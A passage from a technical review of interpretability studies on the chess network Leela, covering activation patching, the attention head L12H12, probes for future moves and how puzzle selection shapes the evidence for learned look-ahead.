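‖c⁺ − c⁻‖₁ + ‖d⁺ ⊙ d⁻‖₁,

where + marks the good line, − marks the bad line, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists of features entry by entry. The first part penalises common features that differ between the lines. The second penalises any differentiating feature that is active in both.

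Poupart trained a linear probe on the features to tell whether a position came from a good or a bad line, but it separated the two only weakly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.566 with the d features, 0.537 with the c features and 0.578 with both. Random guessing would score 0.5 if both kinds of line were equally common. If the d features had captured what makes a line good, they should have done much better than the c features. Poupart writes that the c features did better, which contradicts the reported scores.

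Poupart also presents hand-picked features, including one that seems to concern piece safety and another that seems to concern rook threats. The rook feature responds to both sides' rooks, and nothing in the training separates the player's moves from the opponent's. Poupart notes that turning the board around for Black can also make the same feature look different for the two sides, and suggests comparing only positions with the same side to move. As in the work on AlphaZero, the later positions come from the search and already include the opponent's replies.

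## Interventions on the player's own future move in Leela

Whereas the studies of AlphaZero ran the network on positions from later in a line, Jenner and colleagues gave Leela only the starting position. They then interfered with its computation to test whether its choice of move depends on information about the third move of the line, such as the rook's move to h4 in the knight puzzle.

Leela scores a move from the numbers on its source and target squares, so the researchers guessed that information about a future move would also be on that move's source and target squares. For the rook's move, these are d4 and h4. The large effects came from intervening on target squares such as h4, and the researchers don't know why source squares matter less.

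### Reducing 900,000 puzzles to 22,500

In many positions, a player can find a good move without looking ahead, for example by taking an undefended queen. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela uses look-ahead in every position, so they searched for positions where simple rules would probably fail.

They started from 900,000 puzzles that Lichess had generated automatically from human games. In each one, the side to move has an advantage that only one move preserves. The database also gives the principal variation, and they used only lines of at least three moves. Three further conditions removed most of the puzzles:

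- **A weak network fails.** Little Demon 2 is a convolutional Leela network with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the main network. The researchers discarded any puzzle in which it gives more than 10% to any of the player's moves in the line.
- **Leela succeeds.** Leela has to give at least 50% to each of the player's moves, with the earlier moves of the line already on the board.
- **The reply is predictable.** Little Demon 2 has to give at least 50% to the opponent's reply. If the opponent had several good replies, the player's next move would depend on which one the opponent chose, and there would be no single future move to look for.

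About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, met all the conditions. Most of the others were too easy, since Little Demon 2 could solve them. The researchers used this test instead of Lichess's difficulty ratings, which measure how hard puzzles are for people. They chose the cut-offs by looking at a few puzzles and did not adjust them based on later results.

Sandmann and colleagues, who built on the published code, describe the same filter with different thresholds, requiring Little Demon 2 to give less than 5% probability to the first move and more than 70% to the reply. They selected 23,601 solved puzzles using the original Leela network with its full input of past boards. The two sets are similar in size, and both accounts describe hard puzzles with predictable replies.

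### Altering a position to affect only the stronger network

If the altered board is very different from the original, most activations will differ too, and patching almost anywhere could change the output. The researchers wanted small changes to the board that spoil the best move for a reason simple rules would miss.

Their program makes one change at a time. It adds a pawn of either colour to an empty square, removes a pawn, or moves any other piece to an empty square. This usually gives a few hundred legal boards per puzzle. The program then selects one as follows:

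1. It keeps only boards on which Leela gives the original best move less than 10%.
2. It discards boards on which Little Demon 2's log-odds for that move fall by more than 0.2. A fall of 0.2 would take a move from 5% to about 4.1%. Larger falls often came from obvious changes, such as a new pawn attacking the target square.
3. It discards boards that Leela's value output rates as clearly better for the player, with an increase of more than 0.1 in the probability of winning minus that of losing. On such a board, the original move may have dropped only because a much better one has appeared, such as taking a queen.
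4. From the remaining boards, it picks the one that changes Little Demon 2's move probabilities the least.

The measure in the last step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

D = ½ Σ_a p(a) log[p(a) / m(a)] + ½ Σ_a q(a) log[q(a) / m(a)],

where p(a) and q(a) are the weak network's probabilities for move a on the original and altered boards, and m(a) is the average of the two. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

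In the knight puzzle, the altered square is h6. When the knight gives check on g6, the white queen prevents Black's king on h8 from moving to g8, so Black has to capture the knight with the h-pawn. This opens the file between h4 and h8, and the rook gives mate along it. The mate requires h6 to be empty in the original position, and only that square changes, so the alteration must be an added pawn. The pawn blocks the rook's check, but Black can still capture the knight, so White would lose the knight for nothing.

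Under these conditions, the best move's probability falls from at least 50% to below 10%, so the alteration lowers its log-odds by at least ln 1 − ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 2.2. Replacing all 64 squares after any layer would reproduce this whole effect, which makes it a scale for the later results. The effect of replacing a single square shows how much of the total depends on information stored there.

The selection favours changes that affect later moves in a line, because a weak network's output is more likely to change when the problem is with the first move. This makes an effect on the third move's target square easier to find but doesn't guarantee one, since the program uses only the networks' outputs and never the activations on any square. The changes could also expose another advantage Leela has over a much smaller network, such as having learned more patterns.

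An altered board did not arise from a real game, so it has no past positions. The researchers found that changing the past boards sometimes had a large effect on Leela's output, for reasons they could not identify, so they used the copy trained to work without past boards, which plays equally well. Because this training could in principle have changed how the network works, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching with the original network, using either the real past boards or the current board in every slot. The results were qualitatively the same as with the retrained copy.

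### Patching each square in each layer

With both boards ready, Jenner and colleagues patched the activations at a single square after a single layer each time. The 64 squares and 15 layers (numbered 0 to 14) allow 960 such patches per puzzle.

In the knight puzzle, the square with the largest effect changes twice:

- **Early layers: h6.** The added pawn is the only difference between the two inputs, so at first the information about it is on that square.
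- **Middle layers: h4.** This is where the rook will land on the third move.
- **Late layers: g6.** Leela reads the knight move's score partly from this square.

The effects on h6 and g6 follow from the experiment's setup and how Leela computes its output. The effect on h4 is surprising because that square is empty on both boards, the knight doesn't move to or from it, and Leela does not use the square's final activations to score the knight's move. Yet replacing the activations on h4 with those from the board where the pawn blocks the mate makes Leela much less likely to choose the knight move.

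A natural interpretation is that information about the pawn first reaches h4, where it affects whether a rook there would give mate, and that the result then passes to g6, where it counts for or against the knight move. The patches show where the choice depends on the difference between the boards at each layer, but not exactly what the numbers on h4 represent.

The same sequence appears in the averages over the dataset. Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 reduces the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04. The largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the altered one and the target squares of the first and third moves averages only 0.55 ± 0.01. A reduction of 0.55 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

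The comparison is strict because it uses the most important of 61 squares in each puzzle. A typical square would have an even smaller effect. The opponent's target square has no comparable effect when it differs from the player's.

The figures require the altered square and the two target squares to be distinct. Sandmann and colleagues excluded puzzles in which these squares overlap, as they report the original study did. Of their 23,601 solved puzzles, 20,670 had a suitable alteration, and 12,080 remained after this exclusion. An average from this experiment may therefore describe only about half of the solved puzzles.

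The effect also varied widely between puzzles, which the averages don't show. In *38.3*, a December 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, Jenner told Filan that some of the selected puzzles showed no effect. The researchers examined some of these by hand and often found a plausible reason, but Jenner acknowledged that this might not convince readers. In puzzles that did show an effect, it was often large, and the probability of the best move could fall from 50% or 60% to 10% or less.

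Sandmann and colleagues report that the original Leela network gives the knight move a probability of 70.7%. An average reduction of 1.88 in log odds would lower that to about 27%, so another move could easily overtake it.

Research on the newer BT4 network partly confirms the sequence. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that the features that matter for a move become concentrated on the move's source and target squares over successive layers. This fits the late importance of g6, but Leela's way of scoring moves makes such a pattern likely even without look-ahead.

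### An attention head that connects the third move to the first

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn to find what carries this information from h4 to g6. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other.

The output of a head for square i is

o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j,

where v_j is the information from square j, and the weights A_ij add up to 1 for each i. Leela computes the weights partly by comparing the numbers on the two squares and partly with a small additional network that takes in the whole board.

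In L12H12, the weight from the third move's target square to the first move's target square is often large, and in 29.8% of puzzles it was the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. In the knight puzzle, this weight is A_g6,h4.

Zeroing this single weight, out of about 1.5 million attention weights in Leela, reduced the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the dataset's puzzles. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

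The researchers also zeroed the other 4,095 weights in L12H12 together, keeping only the one from the third move's square. This removes almost everything the head does, yet it had a much smaller effect than zeroing that one weight, so general damage from an unnatural value of zero is a poor explanation for the result. The head's place in layer 12 also fits the results of patching squares, where the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11 and the first move's square dominates after layer 12.

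The researchers chose L12H12 because it had the largest effect on their puzzles, so the result may not hold on others. Sandmann and colleagues tested it on 8,648 puzzles that Leela gets wrong, none of which could have been in the original set of solved puzzles. Zeroing the same weight again caused a drop of more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

In nearly 90% of the original puzzles, however, the drop was 1.5 or less. Look-ahead may matter less in those puzzles, or the information may also reach the first move's square by other routes. There is evidence for at least one other route, through a head called L13H3. Sandmann and colleagues examined 2,068 puzzles that Leela gets wrong, choosing those where the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end and patching had shown an effect on the third move's square. Cutting the connection in L12H12 displaced the correct move from first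 place in 29.9% of them. Cutting the corresponding connection in L13H3 as well raised this to 44.4%. Cutting the strongest other connection in each head instead displaced the correct move in only 7.5%.

### Blocking the consequences of the future move

L12H12 carries information from a later move's square to an earlier one's. Evaluating the later move also requires computing what it would achieve. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Leela does this partly with "piece-movement heads", whose attention weights closely follow the moves of one type of piece.

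They identified these heads by looking at attention patterns in random positions. They found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, or 78 of the 360 heads, spread fairly evenly through the layers. Leela seems to have few heads for queens, and the researchers suspect that it mostly combines the bishop and rook heads instead. They left out kings because few of their puzzles start with a king move, and pawns because different heads seem to handle ordinary pawn moves and captures.

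*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* found similar structure in BT4 and checked it against explicit rules. The learned features it examined in the attention layers need not match individual heads. One feature for the player's knight moves had 100% precision and 61% recall, and one for bishop moves had 99% precision and 86% recall. These features make the idea of piece-movement heads more credible, but they concern moves available on the current board, so they don't show that a network uses such heads for look-ahead.

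To test that idea in Leela, the researchers blocked information leaving the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. In the knight puzzle, they would take the 29 rook heads and zero the weights that carry information from h4 to other squares. Black's king square, h8, could then no longer receive information from h4 through those heads, which should make it harder for Leela to detect that a rook on h4 gives mate.

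The intervention was designed to leave one connection in each head intact, from h4 to the rook's starting square, d4. The aim was to let Leela represent the rook's move while blocking its consequences.

The knight puzzle illustrates the method but is not part of the result, because its line ends with the third move. The researchers used only puzzles with longer lines for this test, so that there were still moves to work out after the third. The intervention reduced the log-odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles.

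For comparison, they blocked information from the same square in the heads for the other types of piece and, in a separate test, blocked information from a random square. Both interventions had little effect. The damage therefore depends on both the square and the type of piece, as expected if Leela computes what that piece would do there.

The 60% figure is much higher than the 10% for L12H12, but it comes from a much larger intervention. In the knight puzzle, it would remove 29 × 63 = 1,827 weights, compared with a single weight in L12H12. It also affects heads throughout the network, including early ones that may compute which lines are open on the current board.

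The researchers acknowledge that piece-movement heads probably have many simpler functions unrelated to look-ahead. A random square is a fairly weak comparison, since most squares have little to do with the tactic. A better comparison would be another square that the same piece could reach with no useful result. Without that comparison, the experiment supports the claim that Leela uses these heads to analyse future moves but does not separate this function from the simpler ones.

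### Effects on Leela's estimate of winning

Jenner and colleagues posted the preprint on 2 June 2024, in a single version that covers only the policy output. The final version, published later that year at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, reports the same main figures and adds tests on the value output.

To compute the value output, Leela reduces the 768 numbers on each of the 64 squares to 32, joins the results into one list of 2,048, and passes the list through a small network. Unlike the score of the knight move, the value output can therefore use the final numbers for h4 directly.

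Jenner and colleagues repeated the interventions and measured the change in Leela's log-odds of winning. The overall pattern was the same. Ablating L12H12 reduced these log-odds by 0.49, which would lower a 50% chance of winning to 38%. The only new finding was that L14H3, a head in the last layer, is very important for the value output.

These results show that the interventions change Leela's evaluation of the position as well as the score of one move. They are not independent of the earlier results, because the policy and value outputs share all 15 layers.

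In the final version, Jenner and colleagues also changed their reason for leaving out puzzles that Leela fails to solve. In the preprint, they wrote that there was no reason to expect Leela to represent the best line in those puzzles. In the final version, they wrote only that it would be unclear which line to look for, since Leela might be representing any of many wrong ones. Later results support this change, because Leela often does represent the correct line in puzzles it fails to solve.

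The description of the findings also changed, from an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in neural networks in the preprint's abstract to "clear evidence" in the final version.

### How the choice of puzzles affects the results

The selected puzzles are hard, Leela solves them, and the opponent's reply is predictable. This selection is sensible for testing whether Leela ever uses look-ahead, but it cannot show how often Leela does so in ordinary games. Jenner told Filan that look-ahead is probably always present to some extent and matters less when simpler rules already give the right move, but the experiments did not test this.

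The selection also produced a set dominated by one kind of tactic. In the knight puzzle, White's first move and Black's reply both land on g6, because Black captures the piece that White has just moved. This is true of 47% of the original puzzles and 83% of the selected ones. From those percentages, the approximate numbers are:

| Target squares of the first two moves | Original puzzles | Selected puzzles | Share selected |
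|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 423,000 | 18,700 | 4.4% |
| Different | 477,000 | 3,800 | 0.8% |

A puzzle was therefore more than five times as likely to be selected if the two squares were the same. Many of these puzzles are sacrifices, which Jenner and colleagues suggest are especially hard for Little Demon 2.

The average would probably have been lower than 1.88 with the original mix of puzzles, because the measured effects are generally much weaker when the squares differ. Square patching and the piece-movement heads show a similar but smaller difference.

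For L12H12, the pattern reverses when the squares differ. Zeroing the other 4,095 weights then does more damage than zeroing the single weight from the third move's square to the first, and more than it does in the dataset as a whole. The researchers suggest that the head may have a different function in these puzzles, though patching its output shows that it matters much less there. The evidence that L12H12 carries information from the third move's square to the first therefore comes mainly from puzzles in which the opponent captures on the square where the player has just moved.

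In those puzzles, g6 is the target square of both the knight's move and Black's capture, so the information L12H12 brings there could belong with either. The researchers tested this on the puzzles where the two moves have different target squares, separately cutting the connection from the third move's square to the opponent's square. This had even less effect than cutting the connection to the first move's square. They conclude that the player's square is probably the important one in the main results too. That is reasonable, but L12H12 may be doing something else in the puzzles with different squares.

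The interventions also leave some doubt about what Leela represents on the third move's square. Jenner told Filan that the researchers could not think of another explanation for such strong effects, but that it was hard to rule one out. Their probe, which predicts the third move's target square with 92% accuracy, makes it more likely that the information is about the move itself.

If Leela does use information about its own future move, it could do so in at least two ways. It might start from the idea of mate on h4 and look for a move that makes it possible. Or it might start from possible first moves, such as knight to g6, and judge each by what could follow. Jenner said in the interview that the experiments do not distinguish between these. The experiments follow only the correct line in each puzzle, so they also do not show whether Leela compares that line with others. *Understanding the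 learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* examines that question, as well as longer lines.

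## Interventions on longer lines and on competing lines

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Diogo Cruz used the same basic tools as Jenner and colleagues on the copy of Leela that works without past boards. The experiments follow lines as far as the seventh move and include positions in which Leela gives two first moves similar probabilities.

### Labels for types of line

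Cruz sorts puzzles by the squares the pieces move to. Each move in the line gets a digit for its target square, starting from 1, and moves to the same square share a digit.

- **112.** The knight puzzle is an example, with target squares g6, g6 and h4.
- **123.** All three squares differ. For instance, White's knight gives check on e7, Black's king steps from g8 to h8, and a white rook gives mate on h5.
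- **11223.** Paul Morphy won his "Opera Game" of 1858 with a line of this type. His bishop took a rook on d7, and a knight recaptured there. He then gave up his queen on b8, the same knight took it, and his rook gave mate on d8.

The labels don't depend on the squares the pieces start from. Cruz split the 112 puzzles by starting squares and found no significant difference in the patching results.

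Longer lines contain several overlapping groups of three moves, each made up of a move by the player, the reply, and the player's next move. Cruz writes the possible patterns with letters, and the size of the patching effect for a move depends on which pattern ends with that move.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the last square | Three-move type | Five-move type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
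| AAC | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved | Strongest | 112 | 11223 |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate | 123 | 11234 |
| ACC | The player captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weakest | 122 | 11233 |

### Patching the fifth and seventh moves

For lines of three and five moves, Cruz reused the puzzles selected by Jenner and colleagues and analysed only types with at least 50 examples. Patching the fifth move's target square lowers the log-odds of the correct first move in most five-move types. The effect is strong for 11223 and barely visible for 11233. The same pattern holds for types beginning with 12, where the effect is largest for 12334, smaller for 12345 and smallest for 12344.

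Patching the opponent's squares had no significant direct effect in any type where those squares differed from the player's, although probes can decode information about the opponent's moves.

Few seven-move puzzles met the original conditions, so Cruz loosened them. The weak network could give the correct first move a probability of up to 20% instead of 5%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be predictable. This left about 2,200 puzzles. Patching the seventh move's square has a small effect in most puzzle types. The order of the patterns is less clear, with AAC and ABC about equal and both above ACC. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead.

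The paper's abstract describes this as processing information "up to seven moves ahead". That count includes the move Leela is choosing, so the seventh move comes six moves after it, and three of the moves in between are the opponent's.

Patching the squares of more distant moves has less effect, for two possible reasons. Leela may represent those moves less well, and probes support this, since they also become less accurate with distance. The other possible reason is that the procedure for altering the board doesn't control which later move the change spoils. If an added pawn ruins the third move but not the seventh, patching the seventh move's square may do little, whatever Leela represents there. The small effects are stronger evidence that Leela uses some information from the seventh move's square than that its look-ahead stops there.

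### L12H12 and the pattern of squares

The head L12H12, which carries information from the third move's square to the first's, varies greatly in importance between puzzle types. When Cruz patched the output of each head in three-move puzzles, the largest effect was 0.73, from L12H12 in type 112, which would lower a move's probability from 50% to about 33%. L12H12 mattered less in the other three-move types, and in 122 and 123 no head had a strong effect. In type 111, where all three moves land on one square, two heads in the previous layer, L11H10 and L11H13, mattered more.

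Cruz then zeroed individual weights in L12H12 on longer lines. In type 11223, the important connections run from the fifth move's square to the squares of the first and third moves. In the Opera Game, these would be the connections from d8 to d7 and from d8 to b8. In type 11233, the important connection runs from the third move's square to the first's, as in the original experiments. In a few seven-move types, zeroing the connection from the seventh move's square to the first's also has a small effect.

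Cruz's explanation is that L12H12 responds to the pattern of squares wherever it occurs in the line. The head responds most to AAC, less to ABC and not to ACC. If AAC occurs twice, as in 11223, the later occurrence usually matters more. The head is therefore not tied to the third move, the only future move previously tested.

Some puzzle types don't fit the rule, including 12334, the type that contains the classic smothered mate. In that mate, a knight gives check on h6, the king retreats to h8, White gives up the queen on g8, a rook takes it, and the knight gives mate on f7. The last three moves form an AAC pattern, so L12H12 should mainly carry information from the fifth move's square. In puzzles of this type, it instead mostly carries information from the third move's square to the first's. Cruz also reports that type 12344 and several seven-move types break the rule. Cruz formed the rule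 from these same results, so it still needs testing on new puzzles.

A mechanism that works at several depths is more like general look-ahead than a rule that applies only to the third move. However, the mechanism does not pass results back one move at a time, as MCTS does. Leela runs each layer once, so L12H12 cannot carry information from the fifth move's square to the third's and then carry the result to the first's. It carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first's.

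### Different heads for checkmates and other lines

Another head in the same layer, L12H17, also carries information from the third move's square to the first's. It has little effect in three-move puzzles and matters mainly in certain longer lines. Cruz describes these as lines that begin with a capture on the first move's square and whose fourth and fifth moves land on different squares. The effect is greatest when the fifth move returns to the first move's square, as in type 11231, where L12H17 matters more than L12H12. Cruz's description is also incomplete, because neither 11222 nor 12223 fits it, though Cruz lists both among the types that depend strongly on L12H17.

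Cruz also compared lines that end in checkmate with lines of the same type that do not. L12H12 has a larger effect in the checkmate lines, and L12H17 has a larger effect in the others, so the two heads seem to have partly different functions. Any look-ahead head might matter more before a mate because so much depends on seeing it, but that could explain only the result for L12H12.

L13H3 has a similar but smaller role in a few five-move types. The functions of L11H10 and L11H13 are unclear, because patching their whole output has an effect in some types, but cutting their connections between the squares of the line has very little effect.

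Cruz also found that L12H12 carries information about the correct line when Leela prefers another move. Leela gets some of the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues tested wrong. In 61.6% of those, zeroing the one weight from the third move's square to the first move's square had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

### Two lines in one position

All of these experiments follow one line per puzzle. To find out whether Leela represents more than one, Cruz looked for positions with two plausible lines, A and B. The main conditions were:

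- The correct line has three moves and does not end in checkmate.
- Leela gives at least 30% to the first move of each line.
- After each first move, Leela gives at least 70% to one reply, and after that reply at least 70% to one third move.
- One of the two lines is the correct one.
- The first and third moves of the two lines land on four different squares.
- The weak network does not find the solution.

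About 1 in 6,700 puzzles in the Lichess database met the conditions (609 of 4,062,423). Both first moves had to be worse on each altered board, so that activations from it would make the network less likely to choose whichever line they concerned.

Patching the square of B's first move consistently raises the log-odds of A's first move. This is expected, because Leela computes the score of B's first move partly from that square. Patching the target square of B's third move also often raises the log-odds of A's first move. Both results hold with A and B swapped. A square that plays no part in line A can therefore affect whether Leela chooses A, apparently because line B would use it two moves later.

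The samples are small. Cruz presents results for four types, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, two of which are below the minimum of 50 used elsewhere in the paper. The type with 71 puzzles is 123425, where the first three digits describe line A and the last three describe line B. In this type, the opponent's reply lands on the same square in both lines, but the player's moves land on different squares.

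The effects were also smaller than in the experiments with one line. Cruz attributes this largely to the probability being split between two moves. One line's first move was also noticeably more likely than the other's in half to two-thirds of the puzzles. The effects were clearest in puzzle types where L12H12 is important. In those types, the head carried information from each line's third move to the same line's first move, with little exchange between the lines.

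Cruz also tried positions in which two different first moves both lead to mate on the third move. None of the Lichess puzzles had two such moves of type 112 as Leela's top choices, so Cruz composed some by hand. In these, L12H12 connected the third move of one line to the first move of the other. But there were only a few such positions, and Leela did not always choose either mating line.

### Competition without a comparison of outcomes

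Internal search means following several lines and comparing their outcomes inside the network. The two-line experiment provides evidence that Leela follows several lines, since information about the player's third move in both lines affects the choice. It does not show that Leela compares their outcomes, because anything that lowers B's score in the policy output raises A's log-odds, even if A's own score stays the same.

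Suppose A and B each have a probability of 45% and all other moves share the remaining 10%. If patching B's third-move square lowers B's score by 0.5, A's probability rises to about 55%, a gain of 0.39 in log-odds. Leela could produce this result by scoring each line separately, without ever comparing them.

The choice of puzzles adds to the doubt. Each Lichess puzzle has only one good first move, so one of the two lines is a mistake, but Cruz selected positions in which Leela gives both first moves at least 30% probability. If Leela does compare the outcomes of lines, the comparison did not rule out the mistake in these positions. A stronger test would make one line's outcome better or worse while leaving it playable, then check whether Leela's preference shifts accordingly. Cruz's altered boards instead make both first moves bad.

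Cruz interprets the results as evidence that Leela considers several lines, but acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The findings on L12H12 are ambiguous in the same way, because a head that responds to a pattern of squares could be part of either.

An informal test by Jenner comes closer to comparing outcomes, because it measures Leela's evaluation of the position. Jenner told Filan that the researchers had set up a few puzzles in which either of two first moves starts a mating attack. Leela's evaluation stayed high when they intervened on one of the moves, but when they intervened on both, it fell by more than the two separate effects combined. Jenner compared this to a logical "or" or a maximum, which is how a search program would value a position with two winning moves.

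The team never turned this into a full experiment, because it was hard to find many suitable puzzles automatically. Simple addition could produce the same pattern. Suppose that the log-odds of winning are −2 without either attack and that each attack adds 5. The chance of winning is more than 99.9% with both attacks, 95% with one and 12% with neither. The evaluation would behave like an "or" when measured as a probability, even though the network only added two numbers.

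*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies a mechanism by which a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, chooses between two plans. Some of the network's activations represent the direction in which a box will later move from each square. The network extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and remove it.

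If two paths leave the same square in different directions, the activations for each direction suppress those for the other until only the stronger set remains. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level with two equally good paths. Normally, one path soon displaced the other, but both stayed active when the researchers zeroed the connections between the two directions.

The Sokoban network has advantages over Leela for this kind of computation. It runs its three layers three times before every action and keeps its activations between actions, so a choice between paths can develop gradually. It also has no opponent whose replies it must predict. Cruz's experiments do not identify any connections in Leela through which one line suppresses another before the policy output.

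## Probes for both players' future moves

The interventions on Leela show that its choice of move depends on information stored on the third move's target square, but they do not show that this information identifies the third move. A probe can test more directly whether it does. Probes also provide most of the evidence that Leela encodes the opponent's replies, since interventions on the squares of those replies have had almost no effect.

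### A probe built like an attention head

Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict where the third move will land, using only Leela's activations for the puzzle's starting position. In the knight puzzle, the correct answer is h4, one of 64 possible squares.

They modelled the probe on L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's square to the first's. The head's weight between these two squares is often large, so the comparison behind that weight might already work as a rough prediction of the third move. But Leela's training did not optimise the head for that purpose, so the researchers trained a new comparison of the same form:

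Pr(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y( h(y)ᵀ Uᵀ V h(t₁) + c )

- t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the first and third moves, and y is any of the 64 squares.
- h(y) is the list of 768 numbers that Leela holds for square y after a given layer, and h(t₁) is the list for the first move's target square.
- U and V are learned tables that each reduce 768 numbers to 32. The product of the two short lists is a single score for y.
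- c is a learned bias. A constant added to all 64 scores would cancel out, so c matters only if it differs between squares.
- The softmax turns the scores into probabilities in the same way as Leela's policy output does for moves.

In the knight puzzle, t₁ is g6. The probe scores every square by comparing its numbers with those on g6, and predicts the square with the highest score. If h4 scored 5 and the other 63 squares scored 0, h4 would get a probability of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 63) ≈ 70%. The probe is called bilinear because the score is linear in the numbers on each of the two squares when the numbers on the other stay fixed.

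A second probe of the same form, with its own weights, predicts the source square of the third move from that move's target square. It receives the true target square in training and the first probe's prediction in testing.

The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of their 22,500 puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy for the target square mostly rises through the network and peaks at 92% (±1 percentage point) after layer 12. By then, L12H12 has already copied information from the third move's square to the first's, which may make the two squares easier to match. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on their own set of solved puzzles and got 90%.

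### What the untrained copy rules out

The tables U and V together contain 49,152 numbers, about three for every training puzzle, so the probe might learn some of the chess itself. But when Jenner and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights, it was only 15% accurate, give or take two percentage points.

Random guessing among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time. The probe does about ten times better than that on the untrained copy, so even an untrained network passes on some useful information about the board. The rest of the probe's 92% accuracy depends on something Leela learned in training.

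The probe may be detecting something other than the future move itself. A trained network also computes which squares its pieces can reach and where they could give check, and a copy with random weights does neither. If Leela's activations mark h4 as a square from which a rook could attack the king, the probe could find h4 even if Leela hasn't singled out the rook's move. A stricter control would use the activations of a weaker chess network that has learned how the pieces move but cannot solve these puzzles.

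Jenner told Filan that the probe alone would be very suggestive but hard to interpret, and that claims about Leela's mechanism would need more evidence. Jenner also described trying to connect the probe to Leela's choice of move. Subtracting the probe's direction from Leela's activations often harmed its play, but random changes did about as much harm. The team had no result in which adding a vector from the probe made Leela choose a different move.

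The evidence that Leela uses the third move comes from patching and ablation. For the opponent's reply, there are probe results but no comparable patching result.

### Reading the opponent's moves

An opponent's reply depends on the move it answers, which makes it harder to probe for than a fact about the current board. Jenner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in a post about their project. They first considered probing for future positions, but did not know how Leela might represent them. It might represent only the most likely future position, several positions with a probability for each, or a separate position for each move it could play now. Puzzles with a single clear line avoid this problem, but a probe trained on them can only show whether Leela encodes the reply to the best move.

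In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz trained probes to predict the target squares of both players' moves, again using an untrained copy of Leela as the baseline. The results for the opponent come from puzzles of type 12345, in which all five moves land on different squares. This matters because on the full set of selected puzzles, always guessing the first move's square would predict the reply's square with 83% accuracy.

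Cruz reports that the probes find both players' target squares with high accuracy, which generally peaks at layer 13. Accuracy falls as the moves get further away, except that it is lower for the opponent's fourth move than for the player's fifth. The probes on the untrained copy also do notably better on the first and second moves than on later ones. The table combines these results with those from patching.

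| Move | Made by | Probe for the target square | Patching the target square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | Opponent | High accuracy, with a high untrained baseline | No significant effect when the square is distinct |
| 3rd | Player | 92%, against 15% on the untrained copy | Average log-odds reduction of 1.88 in layer 10 |
| 4th | Opponent | Less accurate than for the 5th move | No significant effect when the square is distinct |
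| 5th | Player | More accurate than for the 4th move | An effect in most puzzle types |
| 7th | Player | Slightly better than on the untrained copy | A small effect in most puzzle types |

Cruz concludes that Leela encodes the opponent's moves less directly than the player's, and that it may use them in ways that patching does not easily capture. That is possible, but the same results would also appear if Leela encoded the opponent's moves without using them.

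The high baseline for the second move may simply reflect how the researchers selected the puzzles. They kept only puzzles in which even the weak network, Little Demon 2, gives the reply a probability of at least 50%. If a network that small can find the reply, a probe may be able to work out much of it from the bare position. Cruz instead suggests inherent biases or common patterns in chess openings, but openings seem an unlikely source because the dataset consists of tactical puzzles. A high baseline also leaves less room for the probe on the trained network to do better.

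Puzzle selection could also explain why the fourth move is harder to read than the fifth. The filter requires the second move to be predictable, but not the fourth. The Lichess database guarantees that only one move wins at each of the player's turns, but not at the opponent's. If the opponent has two equally good fourth moves, the database lists one of them, and no probe can reliably tell which. The player's fifth move may be the same in either case.

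Suppose this happens in 30% of the puzzles, and the database is equally likely to list either move. A probe with perfect information about the position would then reach 100% accuracy on the fifth move but only 85% on the fourth. The gap Cruz found therefore does not show that Leela represents the opponent's moves more weakly or less directly. Comparing the two probes on puzzles where the fourth move is forced would help settle whether it does.

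Jenner and colleagues also mention an attention head in Leela that seems to attend to the opponent's likely moves, but they did not investigate it in detail and left it out of the paper. They did not test many of their observations systematically because doing so required positions with very specific properties, which they could build by hand but not easily produce in large numbers. Such a head would fit with the maps of the opponent's moves in AlphaZero, but it would be evidence about the best reply only if it distinguished that move from other plausible ones.

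### Why patching might miss the reply

Jenner and colleagues are unsure why the reply's square matters so much less than the third move's. They suggest it may be because the reply is usually obvious in their puzzles, or because suppressing the best reply does not make the player's first move any worse.

The first reason, which follows from the filter, is that when a simple rule can predict the reply, Leela may compute it in several places, so replacing the numbers on one square leaves other copies intact. Cruz acknowledges that patching can miss effects spread over several parts of the network, and explains that the condition on the reply was meant to keep the opponent's moves from confounding a study of the player's own. The puzzles are therefore poorly suited to studying the reply, though they work well for studying the player's third move.

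The overlap between squares makes this worse, because patching a shared square disturbs information about both moves. Overlap is only part of the explanation, since Jenner and colleagues found no large effect of the reply's square even when the moves didn't share it. But the third move's effects are weaker in those puzzles too, so researchers can test the reply separately only where look-ahead of any kind is harder to detect.

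Another problem is that the program that generates the altered boards looks for changes that spoil the player's first move but sets no condition on the opponent's reply. In the knight puzzle, Black can take the knight on both the original and altered boards, so patching would reveal little about the capture even if Leela relied on it.

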